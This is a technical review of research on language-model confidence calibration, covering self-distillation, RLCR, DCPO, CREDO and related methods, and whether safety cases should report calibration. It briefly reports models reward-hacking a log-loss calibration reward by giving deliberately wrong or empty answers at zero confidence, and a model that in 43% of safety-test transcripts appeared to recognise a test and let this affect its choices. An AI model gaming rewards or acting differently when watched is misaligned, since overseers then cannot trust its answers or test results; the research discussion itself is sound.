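Fine-tuning a copy of the model on 800 correct responses written without help changed its accuracy on the AIME24 competition problems from 55% to 51%. Fine-tuning another copy on 800 responses written with help reduced accuracy to 20%, although these responses were also correct. On-policy self-distillation with SDPO also reduced AIME24 accuracy, by about 40% of its original value when the teacher saw the full solution and by less when the teacher saw the solution without its long reasoning.

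To test whether the loss of doubt was a cause, Kim and colleagues penalized the ten words during GRPO. Accuracy fell again, though less than with SDPO. But on chemistry questions, SDPO improved accuracy while making responses shorter and less hesitant. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the problems. The chemistry questions came in only six types, which appeared in both training and testing, whereas the math tests had unfamiliar problems.

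This supports part of Zhang and colleagues' mechanism, since a student learned to write as if it had seen the solution. But a count of doubtful words does not measure calibration. Neither does low entropy, from which *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) infers that a student with a helped teacher is overconfident. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports that training a student to move away from a teacher that sees the solution increases the student's stated uncertainty. But when used alone, this training made responses longer and longer until the model collapsed.

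### Replacing the copied confidence

Zhang and colleagues propose a fix called calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), which takes the answer from the teacher but the confidence from the student's own success rate. The student attempts each training question several times without help, usually eight, and a checker marks the attempts. If three of the eight are right, the target confidence is 0.375. The method replaces the confidence in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt with this number. Training then proceeds as before.

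In the earlier example, the student would still learn from the teacher that is right 95% of the time, but it would learn to state a confidence of about 40%. The target rises as the student improves, because it is updated with new attempts during training. One attempt per question isn't enough, because the target can then only be 0 or 1, and even four attempts left the model overconfident. SDPO already samples several attempts per question, so CaOPD adds only the checking, while SDFT needs the extra attempts as well.

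Each cell below gives the result of ordinary self-distillation, then the result with CaOPD.

| Model and test | Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDFT | 49.1%, 50.0% | 97.2%, 38.2% | 0.486, 0.266 | 0.387, 0.599 |
| | SDPO | 80.6%, 80.3% | 93.5%, 77.0% | 0.157, 0.141 | 0.571, 0.669 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDFT | 67.6%, 70.6% | 99.6%, 69.9% | 0.321, 0.228 | 0.085, 0.555 |
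| | SDPO | 66.2%, 70.9% | 97.3%, 65.2% | 0.298, 0.133 | 0.504, 0.573 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDFT | 45.2%, 44.8% | 88.2%, 52.9% | 0.429, 0.176 | 0.397, 0.568 |
| | SDPO | 63.0%, 64.0% | 94.9%, 86.7% | 0.286, 0.241 | 0.505, 0.654 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDFT | 67.6%, 72.1% | 98.1%, 89.1% | 0.304, 0.177 | 0.503, 0.580 |
| | SDPO | 68.0%, 67.6% | 98.5%, 78.6% | 0.314, 0.180 | 0.494, 0.562 |

CaOPD improved ECE and SPR in all eight cases and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points. In all four comparisons, the SDPO version was also more accurate than RLCR, a method that adds a calibration term to the reward. These results are good evidence that a student can take its answers and its confidence from different sources.

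CaOPD's calibration was worse than the average gap suggests. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, CaOPD with SDFT reduced the gap from 32 points to −0.7, but ECE was still 0.228. The gap was close to zero because overconfidence on some answers canceled underconfidence on others. The model's Brier score was 0.242, worse than the 0.208 it would have scored by always stating 70.6% confidence, which was its accuracy. In three of the eight cases, all with SDFT, CaOPD had a worse Brier score than the model would have had by always stating its accuracy as its confidence.

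The repair also only partly carried over to new tasks. After training on tool use, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358 on science questions, compared with 0.599 after ordinary SDFT, but its SPR was about the same. After training on science questions, it was 95.4% confident and 64.7% accurate on tool use, which was hardly better than before training.

The student's measured success rate may not be the best target. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with the output of a probe that estimates from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. They sampled responses from Qwen3-14B to TriviaQA questions, replaced the stated confidence, and fine-tuned the base model on the results, using ordinary supervised training rather than on-policy distillation. The last two columns are averages over three other sets of factual questions.

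| Confidence in the training responses | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Model's own, unchanged | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Measured success rate | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe's estimate | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Success rates over 20 attempts estimated how often the model got a question right more accurately than the probe did, but training on them produced a worse student. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they depend only on what the model's activations already contain. A success rate also reflects other influences, which the student can only memorize question by question. In support of this, training with the probe's ranking of the responses and the success rates' range of values gave an ECE of 0.145 on the other questions,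 while training with the success rates' ranking and the probe's range gave 0.233.

Neither the probe nor its student detected firm misconceptions. On multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of option order, the probe's average estimate was still 0.67.

### Bernoulli on-policy distillation

The way a distillation loss weights individual tokens can also affect confidence, even when the teacher has no extra information. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, studied a common version of on-policy distillation that uses only the token the student actually wrote. If the student gave that token probability p and the teacher gives it t, the size of the update to the token's logit is

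|ln(t/p)| × (1 − p).

The factor 1 − p makes the update very small when the student is confident, even if the teacher disagrees. At p = 0.99 and t = 0.60, the update is 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005. In the main experiment, 72% of the tokens the student wrote had p above 0.9, but these tokens received 2.4% of the total update.

Bernoulli on-policy distillation treats each token as a yes-or-no event. Its loss is log loss with the teacher's probability in place of the outcome:

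L = −t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p).

The size of the update is then |p − t|, which is 0.39 in the example. Both versions stop changing the token's probability when p equals t, but the Bernoulli version corrects confident tokens much faster. The share of the update that went to tokens with probability above 0.9 rose to 46.5%.

In the main experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the student was Qwen3-1.7B. The student's average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 29.0% before training, 44.4% after the ordinary version of distillation and 51.8% after the Bernoulli version. Two further training runs gave nearly the same difference between the versions. With three other teacher-student pairs, the Bernoulli version's advantage was 1.0 to 2.1 points.

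The Bernoulli version also moved more of the student's tokens out of the range above 0.9 than any other method tested. Faster learning on confident tokens lowered overall confidence because the teacher's corrections often reduced probabilities that were too high.

Cao and colleagues measured calibration on the MATH500 benchmark using sampling confidence, with eight answers to each problem. The Bernoulli version had higher accuracy and a lower ECE than ordinary on-policy distillation. Cao and colleagues plot the difference in ECE without stating its size, and they don't report AUROC. If the models were overconfident, the gain in accuracy could explain some or all of the lower ECE. The comparison is also between two trained students, so it doesn't show whether either was better calibrated than Qwen3-1.7B was before distillation.

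## Experiments that train for accuracy and calibration together

Most of the training described so far rewarded right answers or preferred responses, so calibration changed only as a side effect. Calibration may suffer only because training doesn't reward it, in which case adding a reward for it should improve it without lowering accuracy. If the two goals conflict, improving calibration should lower accuracy somewhat. Label smoothing, the corrected reward signals of PPO-M and PPO-C, and CaOPD mostly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, which favors the first explanation. However, none of them added a calibration reward to reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers.

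### A reward for right answers and honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)².

The subtracted term is the answer's Brier score, so a model's average reward is its accuracy minus its Brier score. A right answer with full confidence receives a reward of 1, a wrong answer with full confidence receives −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0.

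If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance that the answer is right, and it is then p². A model that reports its confidence accurately earns 0.36 on average for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.64 for one with an 80% chance, so it gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. Claiming 95% confidence in the 60% answer lowers its expected reward from 0.36 to about 0.24.

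Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy under their reward gives the answer most likely to be right, as it would under a reward for correctness alone, and states the true probability that the answer is right. Training for calibration therefore doesn't lower accuracy at the optimum. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real training run will reach this optimum, or that accuracy will rise as quickly as it would with the correctness reward alone.

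### Why log loss can fail

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work as a substitute for the Brier score here. An honest model would then earn

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, this is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with zero confidence, earns 0. Deliberate errors are therefore better than honest attempts unless the model has an answer with at least a 65% chance of being right.

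The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer, while the log penalty has no upper limit. With the log penalty, a larger reward for correctness leaves fewer questions on which a deliberate error scores better on average, but no finite reward eliminates them all. Damani and colleagues show that the theorem holds for any proper scoring rule if the reward for correctness is at least as large as the biggest difference between the penalties for a right and a wrong answer at the same confidence.

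One experiment tested this on an artificial task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next one. The model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with log loss, it learned to give such answers nearly every time, which resulted in a perfect Brier score but 0% accuracy. When trained with the Brier penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02.

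The log version did not collapse on real questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Removing the reward for correctness did cause a collapse on this dataset, and the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### RLCR's results

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without its division by the standard deviation.

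The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR, and with the same RLVR model paired with a classifier. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and everyday knowledge.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
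|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR was about one point less accurate than RLVR on HotpotQA but far better calibrated. The RLVR model's ECE equals its error rate, which means it was close to 100% confident in every answer. RLVR still lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose by 23 points. It increased ECE only on the other tasks, though Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration.

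RLCR's confidence was still only moderately informative about whether an individual answer was correct. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 if it had stated its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the prompt, which asks the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Giving the RLVR model the same prompt only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

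A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems for training. RLCR and RLVR had almost the same accuracy on mathematics, 72.7% and 72.9%, but ECE was 0.10 for RLCR and 0.26 for RLVR. On other tasks, RLCR's accuracy was 1.6 points lower than RLVR's, and its ECE was about half as large.

### The argument for a conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward like RLCR's puts accuracy and calibration in conflict. For a single question, their proof compares two gradients, which are the directions of parameter change that would most quickly raise accuracy or reduce calibration error. If the gradients point in opposing directions, a small step that improves accuracy worsens calibration, and vice versa.

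The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The model is overconfident, so its mean confidence c on the question exceeds its accuracy a.
- Its right responses have higher confidence on average than its wrong ones.
- The calibration loss grows as c rises further above a.

Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to a response. Ma and colleagues measure how well the gradients agree in a way that accounts for how each parameter affects the model's output probabilities. The result is

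agreement = −(slope of the calibration loss in c) × Cov(R, φ),

which is negative under these assumptions. To lower its mean confidence, the model shifts probability from high-confidence responses to low-confidence ones. Since the high-confidence responses are more often right, accuracy falls.

The derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target, although the calibration loss also depends on accuracy. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with 95% confidence in its right responses and 85% in its wrong ones. Its mean confidence is 89%, so it is overconfident by 49 percentage points. If training moves 10 points of probability from wrong responses to right ones, accuracy rises to 50% and mean confidence to 90%, so the gap shrinks to 40 points.

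This holds generally, because moving one point of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by one point and confidence by less. If the calibration loss is (c − a)², including the missing term gives

agreement = 2(c − a) × [a(1 − a) − Cov(R, φ)].

The covariance equals a(1 − a) times the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference is less than 1 for an overconfident model, so the covariance is positive and the two gradients agree whenever the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

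The proof therefore holds for updates that pull confidence toward a fixed estimate of accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy and calibration themselves conflict. It also doesn't apply to RLCR, which penalizes each answer according to whether it was right. In the example, the Brier penalty is 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.7225 for a wrong one, so the penalty pushes an overconfident model toward right answers.

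### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), avoids any such conflict by rewarding different parts of a response differently. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the stated confidence tokens only for being close to a target. The target is halfway between the correctness of that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the accuracy of the whole group of answers to the same question. If three of eight answers are right, the target is 0.69 for the right answers and 0.19 for the wrong ones.

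The table shows Qwen3-8B's average results across five mathematics benchmarks. The GRPO rows come from the run described earlier, in which accuracy rose while the model's confidence became less informative.

| Qwen3-8B | Confidence signal | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Verbalized | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Verbalized | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Verbalized | 60.8% | 0.128 |
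| DCPO without separate rewards | Verbalized | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR. Without the separate rewards, DCPO's accuracy fell by 3.5 points and its ECE doubled. This result is better evidence of interference than the proof. On three programming benchmarks, average accuracy was 51.4% for GRPO, 48.2% for RLCR and 51.5% for DCPO.

DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute distance from the target rather than the squared distance. If the model can't tell which of the eight answers are right, it maximizes its reward by stating 0.19 for all of them, since five of the eight targets have that value, but a calibrated estimate would be 0.375. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to calibrated confidence, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward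 they used.

### How much accuracy RLCR costs

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR loses less than one point of accuracy on its training task. Ma and colleagues found an average loss of 3.9 points when they compared RLCR with GRPO that only had to answer, which scored 60.4%. When GRPO also had to state a confidence, as RLCR does, it scored 57.4%. Compared with that score, RLCR loses 0.9 points on average, and it is more accurate on three of the five benchmarks. It is less accurate on the two AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each.

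The prompt alone can't explain RLCR's lower accuracy, however, since the model trained with DCPO also stated its confidence and reached 60.8%. When Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, RLCR was also less accurate than GRPO in all ten combinations of model and benchmark.

Other groups have since trained RLCR models to compare with their own methods. Such comparisons appear in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

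| Measured by | Starting model | Task | Accuracy, ordinary RL | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 60.4% or 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% |
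| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Programming | 58.1% | 55.3% |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |

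RLCR usually lowers accuracy, most often by less than three points. The rows aren't directly comparable because the groups used different benchmarks and training settings. Fan and colleagues' figures are averages over three training runs, which makes them more reliable than figures from a single run.

One possible cause is that RLCR rewards correctness less when the model states low confidence. At a stated confidence of q, the reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one. The difference is 1.9 at 95% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, compared with 1 under an ordinary reward. Once a model has learned to state low confidence on hard problems, RLCR therefore rewards it less for solving them. This would fit the losses on AIME, but no one appears to have tested it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which would cancel the effect whenever all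 the answers in a group have the same stated confidence.

In Fan and colleagues' test, DCPO kept its accuracy, scoring 72.2% on mathematics and 57.6% on programming, but lost its advantage in calibration. Its ECE was 0.217 on mathematics and 0.153 on programming, compared with 0.159 and 0.075 for RLCR.

### Is there a limit to accuracy with perfect calibration?

Xiao and colleagues propose a more basic limit, a threshold accuracy above which a model cannot be perfectly calibrated. They call this the non-calibratable regime. In the calibratable regime below the threshold, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy.

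The limit follows from the paper's definition of the threshold as the highest accuracy of any model with an ECE of zero. Any model with a higher accuracy must therefore have an ECE above zero. The argument doesn't show where the threshold lies, and the 60% in the paper's illustration is only an assumption.

The threshold could be 100%, because two of the paper's theorems assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities. Such a model could give every right answer a probability of 100%, with perfect accuracy and an ECE of zero, so no models would fall in the non-calibratable regime. Less accurate models could also reach an ECE of zero by giving their average accuracy as their confidence on every question, as in the earlier worked example. A threshold below 100% would have to come from limits on what a particular network can learn from its training data.

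The experiments show a trade-off in practice. The fine-tuning described earlier, which taught models only the correct answer letters, gave Tülu 3 8B an accuracy of 64.1% and an ECE of 0.024. A more intensive version, which also trained the model to predict the text of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration, gave a higher accuracy of 83.4% but a worse ECE of 0.090. The other three models followed the same pattern.

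But this extra accuracy was mostly limited to questions from the same sources as the training data. On new questions from ARC-Challenge, both versions of Tülu 3 scored about 80%. Xiao and colleagues also did not apply temperature scaling to the more accurate models, so those models' higher ECE may have been easy to reduce.

### Newer methods

Three methods from 2026 improve on RLCR in different ways.

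CREDO, the method of Fan and colleagues, reads confidence directly from the model's probabilities instead of having the model write a number. After its answer, the model chooses between two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. Its confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the total probability of the two. Training moves this value toward the same kind of target as DCPO's, but with a squared penalty.

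Sampling the confidence as a written number adds noise to the training signal. If a model should state 0.7 but is equally likely to write 0.6 or 0.8, its expected squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. Models also tend to use only a few round numbers. In Fan and colleagues' programming test, half of DCPO's answers shared its highest confidence value, so a user could not tell which of them were most likely to be correct. CREDO's confidence varies continuously, and training can adjust it directly instead of rewarding whichever number the model happened to write.

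CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome was surprising, such as confident mistakes. In one training run on mathematics, it reached 75.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 71.7% and 0.174 for GRPO. Without the extra weighting, its accuracy was 72.1%.

In the same comparison, Fan and colleagues trained a small separate component to predict whether an ordinary GRPO model's answers were right, without letting it affect how the model learned to answer. On mathematics, this gave an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, close to CREDO's 0.094 and 0.933. Training on correctness alone therefore left enough information in the model to produce good confidence estimates. This is further evidence against Ma and colleagues' claim that calibration can't be repaired after such training.

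CalibSFT is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which can only reward the confidence values that a model actually writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. CalibSFT trains a model on its own responses, replacing the stated confidence in each with a target based on the model's success over 50 attempts and on whether that response was right. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the confidence from all of the responses but the reasoning only from those that were right.

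Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all five methods in the study. For RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863, and accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. Fine-tuning alone reached only 58.5% accuracy.

In RL-ARC, from Lee and Lee, the model states two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. The reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty. For a right answer, the penalty grows with the difference between the two confidences, and for a wrong answer, it grows with the confidence in the reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, accuracy was 56.5%, almost as high as with ordinary RLVR and 1.7 points higher than with RLCR. ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.22 for RLCR.

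### New tasks and other confidence signals

The gains partly carry over to tasks outside the training data. In the table, "ordinary RL" refers to the same starting model trained only for correctness.

| Method | Starting model | Training task | ECE on training task | New tasks | ECE on new tasks, ordinary RL | ECE on new tasks, this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.03 | Six varied datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
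| RLCR after CalibSFT | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.086 | Eight general datasets | 0.515 | 0.182 |
| RL-ARC | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.15 | Six reasoning and factual datasets | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| CREDO | Qwen3-8B | Programming | 0.052 | Mathematics | 0.335 | 0.117 |

Each method cut ECE on new tasks by more than half compared with ordinary training. But for every method except RL-ARC, ECE was at least twice as high on new tasks as on the training task. The RLCR model's confidences also still contradicted each other on new tasks. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidences in the different answers often added up to more than 100%.

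A model can also lower its ECE on new tasks by being less confident overall, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC reduced ECE on new tasks from 0.50 to 0.16, but its AUROC was only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Its average Brier score of 0.26 was worse than the model would have gotten by always giving its accuracy on each dataset as its confidence. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC was a more useful 0.69.

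There is less evidence about other confidence signals because most of these studies measured only the signal they trained. The CalibSFT study reports improvements in token-probability and sampling confidence as well as verbalized confidence. RLCR's theorem, however, does not imply that training one signal will improve the others. In the earlier example of two answers with 60% and 40% chances of being right, RLCR's best policy states a calibrated 60%, but its sampling confidence is 100%.

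## Should a safety case track calibration separately?

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and aerospace, car and healthcare companies later adopted it. Some AI developers now include safety cases in their plans for managing severe risks. A safety case needs separate results on calibration mainly if its argument relies on the model's confidence.

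### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state how safe the system has to be, the arguments explain why the system meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the case holds.

One illustrative safety case is for a model that anyone with a free account can use. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries. The evidence includes capability tests, consultations with experts and reports from outside testers.

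The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. They all assume the system is unsafe unless the case shows otherwise, so test results alone are not enough. A developer who reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 also has to explain why that makes the system safe. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published template for backing a claim about cyberattacks with evidence but no argument connecting the two.

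### The assessor's confidence and the model's confidence

Buhl and colleagues ask developers to state how confident they are in each claim of a safety case. This is a person's confidence in an argument, which is different from a model's confidence in its answers. For example, an assessor can be 99% confident in the claim that a model is badly overconfident.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare the assessor to a weather forecaster. A forecaster whose predictions of sun are wrong 1 time in 20 can be 95% confident in the next one. They then examine a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven components that all have to hold. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% in each one (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% in each, confidence in the whole is about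 70%. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for claims about future events, though the required figure could be lower if several separate arguments supported the same claim.

An assessor's confidence can fall for reasons unrelated to the model's calibration. For example, during safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used another AI system to examine the model's internal activations. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate how this changed the model's behavior, so readers can't tell how much to trust the test results.

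If a safety argument uses the model's confidence, the safety case needs a claim that this confidence is accurate enough for the task. An assessor who is only 90% sure of that claim can't be more than 90% sure of a conclusion that depends on it, however good the other evidence is.

### An example with human review

In a hypothetical example, a company uses a model to decide 10,000 insurance claims. A human reviews each decision where the model's confidence is below 90%, and the rest take effect without review. The company then trains the model further.

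| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 86% |
| All errors | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Decisions that pass unreviewed | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of unreviewed decisions that are right | 95% | 88% |
| Unreviewed errors | 200 | 1,080 |
| Errors that go to a reviewer | 1,800 | 320 |

Training reduces total errors by 30%, but unreviewed errors rise more than fivefold. The effect on customers depends on how good the reviewers are. If they correct every error they see, errors reaching customers rise from 200 to 1,080. If they correct none, errors reaching customers fall from 2,000 to 1,400. Assuming all errors are equally serious, the trained model does more harm overall if reviewers correct more than about 41% of the errors sent to them.

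Overconfidence explains only part of the increase in errors. If the model were calibrated, at least 90% of its decisions with 90% confidence or more would be right, so 9,000 of them would contain at most about 900 errors. The model made 1,080, so it is overconfident, but even 900 would be 4.5 times the original 200. A safety case for this system therefore has to report how many decisions pass unreviewed and how many of those are wrong, as well as whether the model is calibrated.

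### Why accuracy tests are not enough

A company that compared the two versions by accuracy alone would choose the trained one without noticing the problem. Accuracy tests would also miss the change in the earlier GRPO experiment on artificial data, where including one division in the algorithm made calibration much worse without affecting accuracy.

Developers also can't reliably predict how calibration will change based on the type of training. General instruction tuning usually worsened calibration, but supervised training on questions like those in the test improved it, and ordinary PPO sometimes did too. A calibration result for one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the next version's calibration.

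Rules about when to update a safety case may not account for this. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer leaves a margin for improvements from further training, defined in terms of 10% of the computing power used in pretraining, and writes a new case once the model exceeds that margin. That may be reasonable for dangerous capabilities, which tend to grow with computing power. But instruction tuning usually takes far less computing power than pretraining and can still make a model badly overconfident, as it did with Gemma2-2B, so a developer could do similar damage to calibration without exceeding the margin.

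More broadly, Feakins and colleagues criticize most safety cases for frontier AI for concentrating on tests at the time of release. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. Measuring calibration after each stage of training would fit this approach. It would show which stage caused a problem while the developer could still change the data or the reward.

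They also object to separate safety cases for individual stages, such as pretraining, because the stages affect one another. Calibration results would therefore be more useful as a distinct set of measurements within a single safety case than as a separate case.

Calibration is often easy to measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard measures need only the model's confidence in each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and programming benchmarks already provide that judgment. Calibration is harder to measure in open-ended writing because many different responses can be good, and researchers haven't agreed on what confidence means there.

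Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also argue that calibration matters more when models act as agents, because an agent may use its confidence to decide whether to act, ask a person or stop. An overconfident mistake at one step then affects the next. Suppose a task has five independent steps, and the agent is 95% confident at each one but right only 88% of the time. Its confidence implies a 77% chance of finishing without an error, but the true chance is 53%.

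### What developers report

Most developers don't seem to publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed technical reports and system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They found results on dozens of benchmarks for every family, but no calibration results. An earlier report, for GPT-4 in 2023, did include calibration results. The review is an illustration rather than a complete survey, and they say they may have missed isolated cases.

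Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on the public part of the AA-Omniscience benchmark in its section on honesty and factual errors. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' results for the Fable versions show the same pattern.

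This resembles the insurance example, in which more right and more wrong decisions go unreviewed after training. But that section of the card has no calibration score, so it doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 became more overconfident or only more willing to answer when unsure. The difference matters because rescaling might correct overconfidence, while a model that answers too readily needs a stricter rule about when to abstain.

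System cards sometimes use "calibration" to mean something other than the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic uses it to describe how well the model judges when and how far to engage with potentially harmful requests. The card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because, when teams used it for scientific work, it tended to overestimate how new minor variations on existing research were. This finding is relevant to anyone who relies on the model's judgment of research, but it is qualitative, and no one compared the model's stated confidence with how often it was right.

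### Can rescaling solve the problem?

Calibration during training may matter less if a developer can correct overconfidence afterward. In the insurance example, whether that correction works depends on how well the model's confidence ranks the 9,000 unreviewed decisions by how likely they are to be correct.

Suppose the 4,000 most confident decisions are 97% right. Rescaling the confidences or raising the cutoff could let only these decisions skip review. That would leave 120 unreviewed errors, fewer than the 200 before training. The company would then benefit from the model's higher accuracy while still reviewing 6,000 decisions, as before.

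Now suppose the model gives all 9,000 decisions the same confidence. Rescaling would lower that confidence to 88%, which is below the cutoff, so every decision would go to a reviewer. This would be safe if the reviewers were good, but the company would lose the savings that led it to use the model. If the company instead let through 4,000 of these decisions at random, they would contain about 480 errors.

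The company has to measure both calibration and discrimination to find out which situation it is in. It also has to repeat the measurement after further training, because the correction can become outdated. The company has good reason not to reject a model for poor raw calibration alone, because rescaling may correct it, but the safety case still needs results for the rescaled confidence.

### Is discrimination more important?

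Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider discrimination less useful than calibration for deployed models, because a good ranking doesn't mean the confidence scores are right. But how much discrimination matters depends on how the system uses confidence.

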